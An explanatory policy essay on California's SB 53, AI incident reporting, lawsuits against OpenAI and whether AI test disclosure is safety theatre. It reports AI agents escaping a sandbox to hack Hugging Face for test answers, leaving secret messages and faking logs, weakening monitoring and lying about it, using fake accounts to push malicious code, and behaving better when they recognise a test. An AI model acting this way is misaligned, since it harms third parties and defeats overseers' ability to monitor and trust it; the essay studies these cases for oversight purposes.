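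A company may change its framework if it publishes the change within 30 days, but OpenAI can say that the clarification in the system card only explained what the framework had always meant. If a court disagreed, it would have to decide whether a passage in a system card counts as a published revision of the framework.

The state would then need evidence about the model. OpenAI designed the proxy tests, ran them and judged the results, so the attorney general would have to show that the company's experts were wrong, and the company holds most of the records needed to do that. Finally, the state would have to prove that the safeguards were missing and not just described under another name. If it won, it could collect up to $1 million per violation.

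Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. The dispute suggests that even these modest requirements are hard to enforce if the plan is unclear.

The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the complaint and accepted OpenAI's reading, or never opened a case.

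### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

A developer lost control of its models, which attacked an outside company without being instructed to. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report such an event only if it fits one of four categories of critical safety incident.

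| Category | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far below the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

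The legislature's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, said at the hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His office later added that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

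Snow was right about the three categories that require actual harm. The law may set the bar for these too high, since the state would almost certainly learn without a report that an AI system had killed dozens of people. His conclusion is less certain for the category about deception.

### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each condition of that category. An incident must meet all the conditions to be reportable, and Arnold and Llerena find some doubt about each.

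Under California's law, the model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. That looks like deception, but they may have just used every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody had reported whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

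The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company. They conclude that the incident arguably meets this condition.

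The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena note that the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage described in the statute. They add that better hacking ability makes a model potentially more dangerous, but that most improvements in AI do too.

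A reasonable counterargument is that the condition concerns risk, so the incident itself need not have caused much harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and an unsupervised attack on a real company is stronger evidence of that danger than a good score on a laboratory test. The state could still answer that a model able to steal test answers might be unable to cause a billion dollars of damage.

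More evidence of deception appeared in late August, after Snow had spoken, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the breach. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. Faking a log looks much more like an attempt to subvert monitoring than taking a forbidden shortcut does. This weakens any claim that the models had been working in the open, though it doesn't settle the argument about catastrophic risk.

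This shows a practical flaw in the category. A developer may know little about what its models did but still has to decide whether an event is reportable, and the state receives no report it could use to check that decision. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reporting should produce information about what models did instead of requiring companies to have it already.

The 15-day deadline is also of limited use because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report later than one that notices immediately and still comply. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days afterwards.

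State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That seems likely, because the bill's reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if no one was deceived or injured. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made some of the same arguments.

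### How the details came out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. OpenAI published more than SB 53 would have required. A compulsory report goes to the state rather than the public, and it can consist of little more than the date and a brief summary.

OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but on terms that excluded much of what an enforcement agency would want to know. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI.

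Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these events either. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI found the breach only while reviewing old records, the delay would point to weak monitoring rather than a decision to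 keep quiet. Either way, SB 53 would have been little help to Australia, because it does not require AI companies to warn the owners of systems their models break into.

Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to the law's category on deception. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The company could still argue that the agent had not used deception to get around the monitoring, because it lied only afterwards, and that neither case demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

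### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, a month after identifying its models as the attackers, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

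This would have filled a gap by requiring developers to look for incidents as well as report the ones they happened to discover. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, and the Medicare case might too. An attack by agents on the developer's own systems would not, since it involves no third party. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder would not qualify either, because submitting a tip doesn't require bypassing security controls.

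The effectiveness of a monitoring duty would also depend on how well the monitoring works. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI's Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor.

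OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and supported it only after Governor Newsom signed it, so its request attracted suspicion. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, said the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had made a similar point to Newsom a year earlier, writing that large companies could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not.

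Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Kimura's argument about start-ups works only if California extends the new duties to smaller companies. OpenAI had a more immediate commercial interest in the change. It was already paying for extra monitoring of its own models and had slowed some work to improve security, so a law requiring its large rivals to do the same would reduce its disadvantage. This self-interest isn't a reason to reject the rule, and Kimura himself said the protections might be necessary as models become more capable.

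The request also came only in the final days of the legislative session. The governor had until 30 September to act on that session's bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) covers the AI and privacy bills that passed and those that Newsom vetoed. The reporting gap seems to have remained after those decisions. In the Carnegie Endowment's report of 10 November, Ziosi and the other contributors wrote that California still had to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's office has said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and the law requires the state to revisit it every year.

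### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, after removing safeguards that it puts on its public models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests.

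The title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Under these older laws, the state doesn't have to fit the breach into one of SB 53's four categories, and it can challenge misleading statements about ordinary security as well as catastrophic risk. It can also ask a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, a remedy that SB 53 does not provide.

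One of the state's allegations, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", is close to a claim that it breached SB 53's central duty. Breaking those policies would also violate SB 53 if they are part of the framework that OpenAI publishes under that law, but SB 53 does not make policies binding if they exist only in internal documents. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that the parties could argue at length about what such policies required.

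The general laws also have a weakness, since they don't specify what a safe test looks like. The court may have to decide how strong a test environment should be and how closely a developer should watch it, with little precedent for either. OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

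The lawsuit also showed how much remained private. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, less than a quarter of that number, although the two counts may not include the same kinds of event. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to a developer's unredacted safety records without a dispute over subpoenas.

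Other developers may conclude that openness is risky. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI published its incidents and faced an investigation, a lawsuit and demands for answers from a coalition of 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Silence might not have protected OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and might eventually have traced it. But a developer whose agents broke into a system without the owner noticing would have a strong reason to stay silent, which SB 53 would often allow.

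On 12 November, four private advocacy organisations took the same legal route against more of the industry, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, an attempted hack of the University of New Mexico's digital library, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. The organisations want a court order, so even if they won, the case would not produce the first fine under SB 53.

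As of early December 2026, California had not announced any such fine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about the incident reports it reviews. That information will not include events like the Hugging Face breach unless the office changes its view of the threshold.

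## When published tests give false assurance

Safety theatre is visible safety activity that reassures people without changing the risk or the decisions about it. The name adapts "security theatre", which the security writer Bruce Schneier used in 2003 for measures that make people feel safer without making an attack much harder.

A published test can give false assurance in two ways. It can be empty, meaning that the result would be much the same whether the product was safe or dangerous, or it can be ignored, meaning that it reveals a danger but nobody acts on it. The test would have been empty if the company with the grid result had given its model ten minutes and no tools, then reported that the model couldn't break in. The company ran a demanding test instead, but if it publishes the result and releases the model unchanged, it will have ignored the test.

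Both problems can arise in good faith. Staff can believe in a test that misses the danger, and executives can read an alarming summary and judge the risk acceptable. But the two problems need different remedies. A duty to act on results doesn't fix a test that misses the danger. It could even encourage such tests, since a company that must act on a bad result has more reason to choose a test its product will pass.

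### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on tests that give false assurance comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year and send the readings to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator could strip auditors of their certificates for false readings, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

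Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the visits and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried a different arrangement at a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied the auditors' pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

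Auditors reported that 93 percent of the plants that stayed under the old system met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. But when the colleges repeated the measurements, 59 percent of the readings exceeded it. Auditors had put 73 percent of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings. The new arrangement cut that to roughly 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from more honest firms joining the experiment.

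The plants also responded, cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other plants, mainly through cleaner waste water. But nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

The regulator's habits probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 percent of the time when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half. Accurate readings mainly mattered for plants that already faced severe penalties, and those were the plants that cleaned up. This suggests that honest measurement changes conduct mostly where somebody is ready to act on it, which is a weakness for a rule that requires only measurement.

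Uninformative audits and weak follow-up also reinforced each other in Gujarat. The regulator considered the audits too unreliable to use, so it hardly reviewed them, which gave auditors little reason to improve them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so they can't say how much each change contributed, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. Under each system, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit. The dirtiest plants appear to have been more likely not to file, much as New York employers seem to withhold their worst bias audits.

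AI companies choose their testers much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. Illinois will forbid basing an auditor's fee on the findings, but the developer will still hire the auditor. Gujarat's remedy would also be harder to copy for AI, because a college can check an auditor's reading by taking its own measurement at the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

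### Models that recognise a test

Even in Gujarat's reformed audit system, auditors arranged their visits in advance, and only the repeat checks were unannounced. A plant could therefore turn on its pollution controls just for the day of the audit.

An AI model can do something similar without advance notice, because it can often tell from the task that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It causes the most trouble in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to lie, cheat or escape control.

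*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, or that it behaved better as a result.

Anthropic has published a measure more closely tied to behaviour. It used tools for reading a model's internal states, and a second model scored the evidence. In 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, objects that the company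 offers almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the published results for the effect of this awareness.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated 34 percent of the time. The rate fell to 7 percent when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. In the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 percent to 53.

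The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one task, which peralice picked because it had been the most revealing in earlier trials. A further check supports it, though. On a wider set of obvious traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

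A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could distort a published score. Suppose a model cheats on 30 percent of the tasks it believes are real and 5 percent of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 96 of every 100 tests, its measured rate is

0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6%

If the model treats all its ordinary work as real, its true rate is 30 percent, five times the published 6 percent. A later model could get a lower published rate just by recognising the other four tests.

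Models also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI's researchers then rebuilt the episode as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

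They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in the same circumstances is the result a company would prefer to publish, but it deserves much less weight because the model may be behaving well only for the test.

Experts can't yet tell whether a good result comes from better training or from the model's awareness of the test. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which was responsible. A customer can't settle the question by reading a system card.

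### Outside assessors inside the companies

One answer is to let outsiders see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception and sabotage, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Outsiders can't examine that monitoring or those procedures by sending the model questions.

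In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave outside assessors inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

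| Assessor and company | What the assessor can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Its own report; Anthropic can't veto it but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits, for four months | Its own report, including the limits of its work; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
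| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, for six weeks | Its own report; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concluded that they fell short of Altman's pledge.

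METR's work at Anthropic gives the best idea so far of what such access can achieve. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in one of its regular risk reports that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. That would be a response to a bad review, but it would not necessarily improve the model.

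Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered the models the company had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company gave details the public could not have learned from the published one: its central estimate was just below two, and the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that the factor was 1.97.

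In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain where they depended on redacted material. The public therefore got an outsider's judgement but couldn't check it. That is better than having only the company's word, as long as the outsider is independent.

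The assessors are not fully independent by the standard of the Gujarat experiment. The companies chose their assessors and wrote the terms with them, and nobody repeats a random fifth of the assessors' work. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. However, Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and it gave METR wider access in the autumn despite METR's critical review in the spring.

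Preparing transcripts for an outside reader can also reveal cases that a company missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

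### How organisations and readers neutralise good information

A test can measure the right thing and still change nothing. Three bodies of scholarship, all older than the AI laws, explain how.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting professor Michael Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure outsiders whether or not the work being audited has improved. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can rarely observe good teaching or good medicine directly, so they examine an organisation's systems for controlling quality, including its policies, records and signed forms, which the organisation then learns to produce.

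In Power's account, an organisation may keep the audit in a department separate from the real work, or may gradually reshape the work around what auditors can record. When a scandal shows that an audit has failed, the usual remedy is another audit. The Illinois law is open to this criticism because its auditors will compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own paperwork.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned discrimination at work but didn't make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Some of these helped employees, but an employer could have all of them and still promote the same kinds of people as before, which Edelman called symbolic compliance.

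Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them. Similarly, a judge deciding whether an AI developer was careless may take a long published safety framework as a sign of care, especially if every other developer has a similar one.

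In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that disclosure depends on too many people doing difficult things well. Legislators have to choose the right information, and companies have to present it clearly. Readers have to notice it, understand it and use it, though they face far more disclosures than anyone could read and often don't want to study the decision. Simpler forms help only a little, because some choices are complicated. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws anyway, because these laws cost the government little and provoke little opposition.

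Their main examples are disclosures to ordinary people, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, which limits what their argument can show about AI. Drinking water and mines became safer after disclosure, apparently because managers and investors paid attention, and hardly any of the benefit came from customers studying reports. The most likely readers of a frontier developer's transparency report are researchers, journalists, rivals and officials. Trying to understand such reports is part of their job, though they may not succeed.

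### The case that AI disclosure laws are theatre

Critics of laws such as California's SB 53 make an argument with three premises:

1. The results do not bind the company.
2. Readers cannot use the results to make the company act.
3. The appearance of oversight displaces stronger rules.

If the first two claims are true, the laws leave people no safer. The third is also needed to show that the laws do harm, because a useless law that blocks nothing only adds some paperwork.

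**SB 53 does not itself require developers to act on test results.** The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and the law would not require it to reduce that risk. ARI adds that a company could lawfully announce that it does essentially nothing about such risks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* describes the law as providing "disclosure of intentions", which is a little unfair, since large developers must also summarise their results. But where a developer's own framework makes no firm promise to respond to those results, the law does not require a response.

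Defenders mostly accept this and argue that a binding standard would be premature. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that because experts have not agreed on what counts as dangerous behaviour, legislators should gather information and write rules about risks that have actually appeared. Models' ability to recognise tests supports this argument. If California had required models in 2025 to show a low cheating rate on obvious traps before release, it might now be rewarding models for spotting traps.

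But in ARI's example, the company has already concluded that its model is dangerous. Uncertainty about which test to require is a weak reason to let the company do nothing.

**Readers cannot use the results.** According to Stanford Law School's analysis, SB 53 produces plenty of disclosure but has no way to check that anybody understands it. Reason Foundation partly shares this concern and warns that routine filings could bury the few that matter unless officials analyse the regular risk summaries that developers send the state.

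Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's November report answer that the evidence is meant largely for policymakers. Under the approach they call "trust but verify," companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the companies' statements. ARI objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check anything, and the Carnegie contributors agree that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. So far the state has relied on companies' statements much more than it has checked them. Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but few defenders of the law are entirely detached from the law.

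Published statements can also become evidence in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public assurances about how strictly it controlled its tests. The state would have had less evidence against a company that had promised nothing. But the state used these assurances only after a break-in, and Edelman's research suggests that such a record can also protect a company.

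### Whether disclosure displaces stronger rules

The third premise is about what legislators would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. The order of events gives some clues.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, cannot have displaced the stronger SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed a year before he signed SB 53. Newsom also does not seem to have thought SB 53 solved the problem, since ARI quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

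New York fits the theory better. After California enacted SB 53, New York dropped its own bill's ban on dangerous releases and adopted a near copy of California's law. But the known facts also fit the possibility that, without California's example, Governor Hochul would have vetoed the original bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and left New York with no law.

Illinois is evidence against the claim that disclosure laws displace stronger ones, because its legislature started from California's text and added yearly independent audits. After the Hugging Face break-in, even OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. Neither event shows that disclosure laws lead to stronger ones, since the pressure in California came from the attack and not from anything disclosed under SB 53.

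Reason Foundation warns that if the reports become routine filings, that failure could push legislators towards heavier regulation instead of away from it. This could take years, though, and a company could release many models in the meantime.

Displacement would be most serious at the federal level. ARI notes that state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can correct a weak law fairly easily, while Congress may take years to update one even when its members broadly agree. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, the disclosure law would block stronger rules directly, whether or not it made anyone complacent. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. On present evidence, the fear of displacement is reasonable and has one good example, in New York, but displacement has not been proven.

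### Signs that disclosure is working

People outside a company can look for several signs, though each can mislead.

| Sign of working disclosure | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company delays a release or changes a product after a bad result | OpenAI's pause of some work with Astra | The company may have had another reason, such as a recent break-in |
| The company publishes a bad result | Anthropic's fourth break-in | An alarming result can also advertise a powerful model |
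| An assessor disagrees in public and keeps its access | METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report | The company may redact the evidence behind the disagreement |
| Somebody else repeats the measurement and gets the same answer | The engineering colleges' checks in Gujarat | A model may recognise the second test as well |
| Results fall on both sides of a threshold | Readings from the reformed audits in Gujarat | A developer produces few results, so a pattern takes years to appear |

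Delaying a release over a bad test result is usually stronger evidence that a company takes its tests seriously than publishing the result, because the company gives up more by delaying. Publishing a bad result is also a better sign if the company does it before deciding how to respond than if it waits until release day.

The clustering of results just below a limit exposed false reporting by Gujarat's old auditors, and looking for the same pattern may be useful for AI too. METR's figure of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 in Anthropic's public statement, is the sort of number that raises suspicion, but one such number proves nothing. The pattern in Gujarat emerged from hundreds of readings. If developers' results for model after model were just under the thresholds they had set themselves, outsiders would have good reason to ask for a second measurement.

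A lack of delayed releases is hard to interpret, because a developer whose models are safe has no reason to delay them. The worst sign is when a developer publishes test results that show a serious risk, then releases the model unchanged and without explanation.

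## Ways to attach a response to a result

A legislature that wanted to stop developers from releasing risky models unchanged could require anything from a written explanation to a fixed delay. Which requirement it chooses matters most when a test result is unclear. If a model shuts down a replica power grid overnight, there is little to argue about, but staff can often conclude only that they can't rule out a capability.

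### One unclear result under five designs

Suppose the company with the grid result tests another model in 20 overnight runs. The model never shuts the replica down, but in three runs it reaches the control system and is still working when time runs out. If its true success rate were 14 percent, it would fail all 20 runs about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a rate that high. To rule out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, the company would need 299 runs without a success.

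The table shows what would follow from this result under each of five designs, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The test could mislead in either direction, because the model might never have finished the attack or might have needed only another hour.

| Design | Who decides | How soon | If the model is really harmless | If the model is really dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain publicly why the company took no action | The company | By release day | The company has published an awkward page | Customers have the model; the page may help someone sue later |
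| Reduce the risk by means the company chooses | The company, unless a regulator or court objects | Days or weeks | Customers put up with needless restrictions | The safeguards may prevent an attack if they are strong enough |
| Obey a preset threshold with a fixed consequence | Whoever set the number in advance | At once | A strict rule may block the model anyway | A loose rule lets the model through |
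| Wait for a regulator that can delay or stop the model | Officials | Weeks or months | The release is late | Officials may stop it, if they read the evidence correctly |
| Wait a fixed time before using the model to build a stronger one | Nobody, once the law sets the period | At once | Research slows for no reason | Staff have more time to find the danger, but customers may already have the model |

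A duty to explain a release would burden the company least, and California nearly enacted one. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish their reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The company here might still have owed no explanation, because it hasn't concluded that its model poses such a risk. Legislators could close that gap by requiring an explanation whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, but developers would then be less candid in their reports. "We could not rule out that the model can attack a grid" and "the model did not shut down the grid in any run" are both true of the same test, and the company's lawyers will prefer the second statement if only the first creates a duty to explain.

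A duty to reduce the risk works better when the danger is uncertain. The company can add filters, or limit the model's hacking features to customers it has vetted, without first proving that the danger is real. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4, and the European Union's AI Act already contains a duty of this kind. It is hard to decide how much risk reduction is enough. A company that chooses its own safeguards will tend to choose the ones that annoy customers least, and a regulator that would object may not learn of the choice until the model is on sale.

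### What a threshold does to the test

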